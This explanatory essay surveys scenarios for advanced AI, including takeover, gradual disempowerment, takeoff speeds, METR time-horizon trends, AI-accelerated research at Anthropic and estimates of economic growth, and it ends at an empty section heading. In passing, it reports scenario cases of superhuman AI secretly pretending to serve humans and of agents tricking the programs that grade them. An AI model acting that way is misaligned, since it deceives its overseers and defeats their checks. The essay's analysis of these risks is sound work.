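# The range of possible futures for advanced AI, and how quickly each could arrive

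## What are the main futures, and how do they differ?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought. Since the early 2020s, most of the attention and money has gone to large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can answer questions, write software and, as "agents", carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. People who know these systems well disagree about where they lead. Some expect a useful technology much like earlier ones. Others expect changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but happening over a few years, and some of them think that humans could lose control of the world altogether.

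### Five outcomes and four questions

Most of the futures under discussion are versions of five outcomes.

One possible future is modest impact. AI replaces some jobs and makes others easier, but the gains are no larger than those of earlier technologies, perhaps because a system reliable enough for most work costs more than the person it would replace. Another is a market crash, in which the companies and lenders that paid for chips and data centres earn much less than they hoped, share prices fall, and new funding dries up. A third is rapid transformation that goes well, in which AI takes over a large part of research and office work, output grows far faster than before, and most people benefit.

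The remaining two futures concern power. In a sudden takeover, AI systems quickly gain decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes. In a gradual loss of control, which researchers also call gradual disempowerment, firms, governments and households hand decisions to AI one by one, each time because it is cheaper or better at the job. After enough of these handovers, people have little influence left, even though nobody seized power.

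More than one of the five futures could come true, because they concern four separate questions: how capable AI becomes, how far it changes the economy, whether investors get their money back, and who stays in control. A market crash concerns investors' returns. Modest impact concerns the economy, and it is compatible with very capable systems that firms are slow to adopt. A takeover requires capable systems, but it could happen whether or not investors had done well beforehand.

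Share prices can crash even if AI is a transformative technology. A share price depends on the profit that buyers expect the company to collect. Investors can lose money on a technology that works well if they pay too much or too early, or if competition passes the gains on to customers. *The future of AI*, a set of stories from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes two examples. In one, terrorists use an AI model to help them make a virus, the authorities contain it only just in time, and the stock market crashes while productivity soars. In a milder one, AI shares collapse after a disappointing new model, but tens of millions of people keep using their coding assistants and research tools.

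Modest impact and rapid transformation cannot both be true of the same economy over the same years, although one could follow the other. Modest impact and sudden takeover, however, could both happen in the same period. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe a case in which capabilities climb quickly inside a laboratory before outside firms have made much use of them. Economic statistics would look ordinary until quite late, and outsiders would have little other evidence of what was happening.

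### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

AI capability is usually measured against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. These are reasonable working definitions, but the terms have no standard ones, and Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions from the forecasting literature and industry. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that can do most economically valuable work. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A third scores models across ten domains taken from the psychology of intelligence, giving GPT-4 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects on the economy and society rather than its capability, as AI that changes the world at least as much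 as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the outcome is worded. Machines outperforming humans at every task and the full automation of labor sound much alike, but in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND review cites, the median date for the first was 69 years earlier than for the second.

Even with the definition settled, "AGI has arrived" could refer to three different moments. A company may first have such a system in-house. Later, many people may use it in products. Later still, its effects may become large enough to measure in productivity, employment or the balance of military power. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

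Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Developers work on it partly by having people judge a model's answers and training the model on those judgments, but this works less well when the answers are too difficult for people to judge. The Centre for Future Generations uses "scalable alignment" to mean a still-hypothetical method that would reliably keep systems to their developer's goals even then. Much of the argument about takeover is over whether anyone will find such a method in time. Alignment does not determine who stays in control, however, because a system that does exactly what its owner wants could belong to a dictator.

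### Onset, duration, and the difference between a scenario and a forecast

People use "timeline" for two different lengths of time. Onset is how long until a process begins, and duration is how long it takes once it has begun. An avalanche may be weeks away and last a minute. Anyone living below the slope would want to know both, because they would have weeks to move out but could do almost nothing once the avalanche started.

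For AI, the onset is the date AGI arrives, and the duration is the length of takeoff, the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose terms Sarma and colleagues borrow, called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The speed of takeoff is separate from its start date, so someone can expect AGI very soon followed by a gradual climb, or AGI late in the century followed by a fast one. The RAND review notes that *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario with a very early onset, may still be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

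A scenario is a consistent account of how events could go, with no claim that it is likely. A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event, so it can turn out wrong. Scenarios also contain dates, so the two are easy to confuse. In the darkest scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, for example, small drones assassinate dozens of political and corporate leaders in early 2032. The centre describes its scenarios as "not predictive", and the date is there to keep the events in order.

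Scenarios are useful even when people don't agree on how likely they are. Defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for AGI in the same way. But readers may remember a vivid scenario and forget that nobody claimed it was likely.

### Three ways of dividing the possibilities

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, sorts the possible futures with a short decision tree. The first question is whether AI fizzles. Aaronson and Barak compare that future, "AI-Fizzle", to nuclear power, which caused great excitement but then left most of its potential unrealised for decades. One way this could happen is if each gain in reliability takes so much more data and computing power that humans remain more cost-effective for most jobs.

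If AI does not fizzle, the futures differ first in whether civilisation recognisably continues. If it does, AI remains a tool, with effects on the scale of the industrial or computer revolution. People either benefit ("Futurama") or suffer ("AI-Dystopia"), with mass surveillance, lost jobs and a tiny rich elite. AI-Dystopia also removes an old safeguard against tyranny, the ability of human soldiers and officials to refuse orders. If civilisation does not recognisably continue, AI improves itself without needing human data or hardware. It then either treats people with godlike benevolence ("Singularia") or wipes them out through hostility or indifference ("Paperclipalypse", after a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is making paperclips).

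The tree is most useful for showing that Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on nearly the same technical assumptions, so knowing how capable AI becomes would not tell anyone which of the two to expect. The final fork, between good and bad, is the weak point because it is partly a matter of taste. Aaronson and Barak concede that one person's Futurama could be another's AI-Dystopia. They also say that the five worlds are extreme cases and that the world could move from one to another. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Five Worlds of AI* made what seems a fair objection to the method, which sorts futures by outcome alone and then picks examples that lie far apart. Even the fizzle covers a range of outcomes. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024), Aaronson allowed that language models that never got qualitatively beyond GPT-4 might still matter as much as the Internet.

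Whether superintelligence leads to Singularia or Paperclipalypse depends on what it would want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would destroy humanity, commented on the original post that an AI could be dangerous without having a single weird goal. It might have thousands of desires, most of them easy to satisfy, but if the rest call for using up every resource within reach and none calls for happy humans, the outcome would still be Paperclipalypse. Barak answered that this still assumes extraordinarily strong goals. He argued that humans have learned to conserve species and resources partly because they cannot foresee what they will need, and that an AI facing the same uncertainty would have the same reason for care. By Barak's argument, an AI would have some reason to keep humans alive, but much less reason to leave them in charge. In the loss-of-control story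 from the Centre for Future Generations, for example, machines run the planet while people live comfortably in enclaves they are not allowed to leave.

That story comes from a larger, more mechanical exercise by the Centre for Future Generations. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the paper version of the centre's scenarios, calls the technique morphological analysis. The team chose nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether the major powers sign a binding safety agreement. These factors allow 512 combinations. The team removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest.

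The five published scenarios differ mainly in whether AI automates AI research and whether one actor dominates. In "Plateau", progress stalls and AI settles into narrow, useful products. In "Big AI", a few American companies own the agents that everyone depends on. In "Diplomacy", a rogue-AI incident frightens governments into cooperating. In "Arms race", the United States and China compete, and in "Take-off", AI improves itself until it leaves human researchers behind. Each scenario then splits into two endings, which is useful because the same technology can end up under different control. In Take-off, the superhuman systems either continue to serve human welfare or turn out to have been pretending to.

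In the happier of those two endings, economic growth reaches double digits and people are healthier and safer than ever. But they can no longer follow how the economy works, many drift away from politics, and the AIs no longer act solely in human interest. This reads as both a rapid transformation that goes well and a gradual loss of control.

The set leaves out a world in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. The authors considered it plausible but thought misuse more relevant to policymakers, so the number of grim scenarios doesn't indicate how likely a grim future is. They also finished the text in April 2025. In Plateau, funding grows scarce and progress flattens by late 2026, but Sarma and colleagues, writing early in 2026, counted major new models from four laboratories within 25 days at the end of 2025. A plateau may still come, but the scenario's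 date for it already looks too early.

Sarma and colleagues group people by their views instead of grouping the possible futures. "Scaling maximalists" expect today's methods, with more computing power and minor improvements, to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think that deep learning, the technique behind current models, needs new ideas before it can produce AGI, and they disagree about whether that will take one decade or several. Yann LeCun, for example, argues that language models have no internal model of the world and cannot plan. "Economic skeptics" may accept rapid technical progress but doubt that AI will spread into everyday use as quickly, because regulation, liability, a shortage of robots and the time firms need to reorganise could all slow it down.

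The review notes that economic scepticism is not on the same scale as the other two positions, so one person can be a scaling maximalist about what AI will be able to do and an economic sceptic about its effect on production. The review is limited as evidence because it is a synthesis of other people's work, mostly drafted by language models and checked by the human authors. It also largely assumes that investment and progress continue and does not develop the case where they stop, so it has no real counterpart to AI-Fizzle.

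| Source | How capable AI becomes | How far the economy changes | Whether investors get their money back | Who stays in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson and Barak | Yes | Loosely, by comparison with past revolutions | No | Yes |
| Centre for Future Generations | Yes | Yes | Only as an event in some stories | Yes, mainly in the endings |
| Sarma and colleagues (the three groups) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

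The column on investors is nearly empty. The Centre for Future Generations considered a global economic crisis, but only as an outside shock that would make it harder for AI developers to raise money. Sarma and colleagues read the big technology firms' spending as an implicit forecast that AI will become very capable. They treat this reading with caution, because the firms that spend the most also make the boldest predictions. A company may also build because it fears a rival will get there first, in which case its spending is weak evidence about capability and even weaker evidence about profit.

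## How fast could AI capabilities advance, and could they stall?

Tests of AI models are a better guide to future capability than company spending, and since autumn 2026 data has also been available on how much AI speeds up AI research. That evidence has made a rapid acceleration harder to dismiss, but it does not rule out a stall before 2030.

### Four classes of progress to 2030

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, sorts the possible paths of AI progress into four classes in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that began with a 2023 summit of governments, adopts these classes. It calls all four plausible and gives no probabilities.

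In the lowest class of scenarios, progress stalls. AI systems in 2030 can quickly do tasks that would take a person hours, but they still invent facts, lose track of long tasks and depend on people to supply context and check the results. Progress stalls because today's methods hit fundamental limits after 2025. Bigger training runs and more elaborate reasoning bring smaller gains, or developers cannot get enough computing power, or investment falls sharply, and no major new algorithm compensates. The speed of passenger aircraft followed a similar path, rising quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelling off at about 500 knots.

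If progress only slows, AI becomes a useful assistant that can operate a computer, remember what matters and correct some of its own mistakes, but is still poor at learning new skills. Developers keep getting gains from scale and better algorithms, but reasoning skills carry over to new subjects less well than they had hoped. Investors see lower returns, and shortages of hardware, data and energy hold back expansion. Antibiotic discovery followed this pattern, moving fast from the 1940s to the 1960s and slowing once researchers had found the drugs that were easy to find with existing methods.

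If progress continues at its recent pace, AI systems in 2030 would do many professional computer tasks that take a person a month, with people giving only high-level direction. For this to happen, computing power and data would have to keep growing without hitting a serious limit before 2030, and developers would have to make progress on continual learning, the ability to learn lasting skills while in use. The precedent for such sustained progress is Moore's law, under which computing power on a chip doubled about every two years for five decades.

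In the highest class, progress accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and can work like a human-level remote employee, though robots still lag behind people in most physical work. Scaling continues at the same pace or faster, algorithmic breakthroughs add further gains, and AI coding assistants contribute more and more to AI development. DNA sequencing followed a similar course between 2000 and 2020, improving faster than exponentially because of new methods.

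These comparisons are easier to apply in hindsight. An engineer in 1955 could have drawn aircraft speed as a steadily rising curve too.

### What the trend lines measure

The best-known evidence of rapid progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR collects tasks, nearly all in software, and estimates how long skilled people need for each. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on the curve is 50 percent.

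*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of successive models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached 12 hours.

A 50 percent success rate is low for most work. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Extrapolating the same curve would put the horizon at about 2 minutes for 95 percent success and under 10 seconds for 99 percent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language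 models, regards reliability as their main problem, and complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that nobody has data for success rates that high.

Requiring a higher success rate shortens AI's time horizon but doesn't stop it from growing. Bengio and colleagues give an 80 percent horizon of about 30 minutes, meaning that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people that long. This horizon doubled roughly every seven months over six years, and they note that on this trend AI could complete hours-long software projects in 2027 or 2028. AI reached that length earlier on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam, a critic of these charts, puts the 80 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026.

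METR's tasks have also become too easy to measure the best models. The method needs some tasks that a model fails, because without them the estimate has no upper limit. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that with a range this wide, the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical accident. Marcus replies that the same tasks would still separate models at a success threshold of 80 or 95 percent. That is true, but many readers have drawn their conclusions from the 50 percent chart.

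The tasks also differ from real work in ways that METR itself lists. A computer can score every one of them automatically, hardly any involve scarce resources or punish mistakes, and none requires dealing with other agents. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the human times come from a small and unrepresentative sample, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. That seems too strong, because poor sampling of the human testers could hardly explain a more than thousandfold rise, from 30 seconds to 12 hours. But the criticism weakens any claim that a 12-hour horizon means AI can do 12 hours of an ordinary job.

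A broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. This helps because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, models often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years. Naam notes that among the models in METR's sample, each doubling of the 80 percent horizon went with a gain of about five ECI points. A straight line on the index therefore corresponds to a constant doubling time for the horizon, and a steeper line to faster doublings.

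Mythos Preview was a smaller jump on the ECI than on METR's chart, and Marcus cites an analysis that puts it close to the existing trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Mythos Preview benefited from being unusually large, in which case progress might return to a slower pace. Data from later in 2026 are evidence against a one-off jump, but they come mostly from inside one company.

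### How an intelligence explosion would work

In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI research, so that each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Better AI adds research effort, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on which effect is larger.

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for instance by how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to A. Then:

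growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

The constant k sets the initial pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the return to research effort, so doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Doubling A divides the growth rate by 2^β because researchers have used up the easier improvements. When AI supplies the effort, doubling A also doubles the effort, so each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

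Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. The results below assume that β is 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months.

| Return to research effort (λ) | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | Same length | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 39 months | About 15 years |

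With λ at 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 46 months. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls this hyperbolic growth. It notes that in a finite world, frictions typically slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where those frictions would set in for AI.

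Estimates of λ and β are rough, and Bengio and colleagues describe the empirical understanding of this feedback loop as minimal. Past trends allow a crude estimate of the ratio of λ to β, which equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort when growth is steady. The computing power needed to reach a given performance has fallen about threefold a year, though Bengio and colleagues say that studies of language models are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Computing power in the largest training runs, one possible stand-in for research effort, has grown about fourfold a year. These figures give a ratio of about 0.8, with a range from 0.5 to 1.3. An explosion needs a ratio above 1, so the range includes both outcomes. If research effort actually grew more slowly than computing power, the ratio would be higher.

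Limits on computing power could matter even more than the value of λ, because research requires experiments that run on chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling A might raise effective research effort by only 41 percent (a factor of √2) instead of 100 percent. A return of 1.2 would then work like a return of 0.6, and the ten doublings would take more than 23 years instead of 35 months. The slowdown would be smaller if companies kept adding chips.

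The time experiments take slows progress less at first. If each doubling had to take at least three months, perhaps because training a model takes that long, the ten doublings would take 38 months instead of 35. After that, though, progress could never be faster than one doubling every three months.

Genewein and colleagues informally define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They consider three routes to it besides this loop: scaling up human-level AI, finding a new technical approach, and joining many AI agents into a collective. Several of these could happen at once. All of them would benefit from growth in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, multiplying factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3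 for more efficient algorithms. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. But if each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, capability would still rise only by the same amount each year.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that Claude, its family of models, wrote over 80 percent of the code the company adopted. On an internal test of how much a model can speed up training code, the speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, notes that these figures are unaudited and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public. Anthropic's engineers were also producing eight times as much code as before, but the company's *When AI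 builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

Even an accurate measure of personal productivity would overstate the effect on research as a whole. If half of all research work became 12 times faster and the other half stayed the same, research overall would be only about 1.8 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* equates a real fourfold acceleration of labour with having every employee work four hours in each hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking, in terms of value to the company. It described such an acceleration as very unlikely in April 2026.

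METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the overall effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and had access to internal benchmark scores and data on computing power. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

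The main evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR's best guess was that the use of AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it treats that number as highly uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster.

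Before these findings, Anthropic's official position was more cautious. Its warning threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In a public document in August 2026, the company said it had not reached that threshold. In the private version, it put the speed-up at just under twofold and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR thinks it plausible that models from mid-July had already passed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

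Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that it is hard to say by how much (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

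The acceleration is also smaller across the industry. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted (Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*).

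A twofold speed-up within a year does not show that the loop can sustain itself. In the model above, with λ at 1.2 and β at 1, software has to become 32 times better before its growth rate doubles, which would take more than two years starting from the usual threefold improvement a year. If AI is the main cause of Anthropic's faster progress, the most likely explanation is that researchers gave it a growing share of their work. They can hand over that work only once, so after AI does nearly all the research, further acceleration depends on whether λ exceeds β. One year of data from a period of partial automation is weak evidence about that.

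OpenAI's measurements suggest that AI can do less by itself than projections from ECI scores imply. In September and November 2026, the company published data on how often its models succeed at real research tasks of different lengths, and Google DeepMind released a similar chart. From these, Naam calculates 80 percent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is already adjusted upward for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. The horizons projected from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR's reference times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. After a tenfold adjustment for this, the projections are still three to four times too long.

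A twofold acceleration is possible even if AI has short time horizons. METR's interviewees said that AI mostly helps human researchers and seldom contributes on its own, so a model that reliably handles many small jobs could still save them a great deal of time. Larger independent projects are harder for AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. People had needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each further one percent improvement. The AI agents were better value than human labour only on budgets below a limit that ranged from zero to $3,300, depending on the model. The two best agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. Newer models may do better, but in this small test, returns fell quickly as the AI agents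 spent more.

Before these results came out, forecasters doubted that there would be a large acceleration. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20 percent that, in the next few years, six years of progress like that from 2018 to 2024 would happen in two. Skilled general forecasters gave 8 percent. Progress that fast would be a threefold acceleration, which is at the top of METR's range for Anthropic alone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The METR estimate is a good reason to raise these forecasts, but the missing evidence makes it hard to say by how much.

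### What could cause a stall

A shortage of money may slow AI progress before any technical limit does. A frontier training run already costs about $500 million in computing, and Bengio and colleagues cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Hardware spending has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and five more years at that rate would multiply it almost a hundredfold. Investors will pay only if they expect revenue to follow, and a market crash could cut off funding sooner.

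Better models do not guarantee revenue, because customers may not value the improvement. Developers rely on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the computing power used in training and a model's measured performance. These laws have held over a very wide range of model sizes, but they predict only technical scores. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted.

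Electricity looks less likely to stop progress this decade. If current growth continues, the largest training runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, compared with 1.2 gigawatts for OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre. Bengio and colleagues think planned construction in the US can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, which is enough for much of that range but not its upper end. They are less sure whether chip factories can keep up, and export controls could make chips scarcer in some countries.

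Data is a more complicated limit. The public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and developers already train models on nearly that much. Video could supply at least a hundred times as many tokens, but a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph. Models can also generate their own training data. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and it may be one reason mathematics has advanced so fast. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in a form that a computer can verify.

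Most work can't be checked automatically, and training on unverified output can make errors build up from one generation of models to the next. Automatic checking can also fail. In the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, agents learn to trick the programs that grade them instead of learning the task. A stall could therefore be partial, with AI still advancing in mathematics and code but improving only slowly at management, law or long-term planning.

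Some critics think that language models are the wrong approach. LeCun argues that they lack an internal model of the world. If so, they should struggle with physical work and unfamiliar situations, and current systems are weak at both. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to added tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results, and less to larger models. If he is right, extrapolating from scaling alone is risky, but his explanation does not itself imply a stall, because developers can keep adding tools. The critics' case would look much stronger if progress on real research tasks flattened while benchmark scores kept rising. Naam's reading of the OpenAI data from June to October 2026 points somewhat in that direction.

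METR saw no sign of a major obstacle at Anthropic in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. But Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in this conclusion and that its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Developers may also slow down by choice. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor (Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

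Existing AI abilities would keep getting cheaper even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Some of those efficiency gains might also end in a stall, but even a few more years of them would let ordinary firms afford today's most expensive uses of AI.

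## How much could AI add to economic growth?

Cheaper AI raises output only where people use it for work that takes time or money today. Economists therefore start by asking how much of that work AI will take over or speed up, and how much time or money it will save on each task. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists published forecasts ranging from an extra 0.1–0.6 percent a year, from the consultancy McKinsey in 2023, to 18 percent a year, in a 2024 scenario by Korinek and Suh in which AGI arrives. For comparison, US output per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years.

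### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, in the United States over ten years.

He began with the share of work that AI could do or help with. Weighting each occupation by its share of total wages, he found that 20 percent of US labour tasks were exposed to AI in this sense. He then assumed that using AI would be profitable for 23 percent of those tasks, because for the rest it would cost more than it saved. That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. In experiments with early AI tools, the average saving in labour costs was 27 percent. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the saving in total costs comes to 14.4 percent. Multiplying the three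 numbers gives the gain in TFP:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years

This multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem (1978). In an efficient economy, a small cost saving on one activity raises total productivity by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of spending. If accounting makes up 2 percent of spending and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy gains 0.2 percent, because people have that much more money to spend on other things.

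Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, would rise by more than TFP because higher productivity encourages investment. Acemoglu estimates a GDP gain of 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the ten years if capital grows in line with productivity, and up to 1.56 percent if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier kinds of automation. He adds that not all of the extra GDP would make people better off, since they would have to consume less to pay for the investment.

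Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66 percent is too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because success is easy to measure. If 27 percent of the exposed tasks are harder and yield only a quarter of the saving, the TFP gain falls to 0.53 percent.

Events since 2024 have cast doubt on the first two inputs. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) and depends on the price of AI. Acemoglu found that the gain was still only around 0.9 percent after allowing for cheaper chips. But if computing costs keep falling as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, many uses that lost money in 2024 could soon be profitable. The 20 percent may also be too low. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that low estimates consider only models like GPT-4. This is a little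 unfair to Acemoglu, whose exposure figures allowed for some expected improvement. But today's agents can do hours of software work that the chatbots of 2023 could not.

He also left out the possibility that AI changes how science works, because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. AI's recent results in mathematics make that assumption less certain, though a proof by itself adds almost nothing to economic output.

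The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If half of all tasks were exposed to AI and using it were profitable for 80 percent of them, the same multiplication would give a gain of 5.8 percent. Over a decade, that is still only about 0.6 percent a year.

### Bottleneck tasks

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small savings but less so for large ones. A task that becomes nearly free also becomes a tiny part of what people spend, so making it even cheaper adds very little to output. Output depends more and more on bottleneck tasks, which stay slow or costly however productive everything else becomes. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, calls these tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive.

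A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the economy consists of two equally important groups of tasks, A and B, and that AI speeds up only group A. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people use more of one thing in place of another when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of A raises its use relative to B by only about 5 percent. If A and B stand for the amount of each kind of work the economy gets done, and both start at 1, then:

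output = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

Holding B at 1 gives these results:

| Amount of A | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |

Even if group A became infinitely productive, output would at most double. A doubling over ten years would add about 7 percent a year to growth, while one over thirty years, perhaps because firms are slow to adopt AI, would add 2.3 percent. After that, growth would depend entirely on group B.

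The ceiling is this low partly because the example holds group B fixed. If everyone whose work AI took over in group A moved to group B and was just as productive there, B would double and total output would quadruple. Over ten years, that would be growth of about 15 percent a year. In practice, accountants cannot quickly become nurses or electricians, so the economy would probably end up between these two cases. There is also no ceiling if the elasticity is 1 or higher, and economists have estimated values on both sides of 1.

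Jones and Tonetti built a full growth model around bottlenecks, in which tasks done by slowly improving human labour hold back output. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that in this model output is 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones reaches such conclusions even though he expects AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes.

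### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

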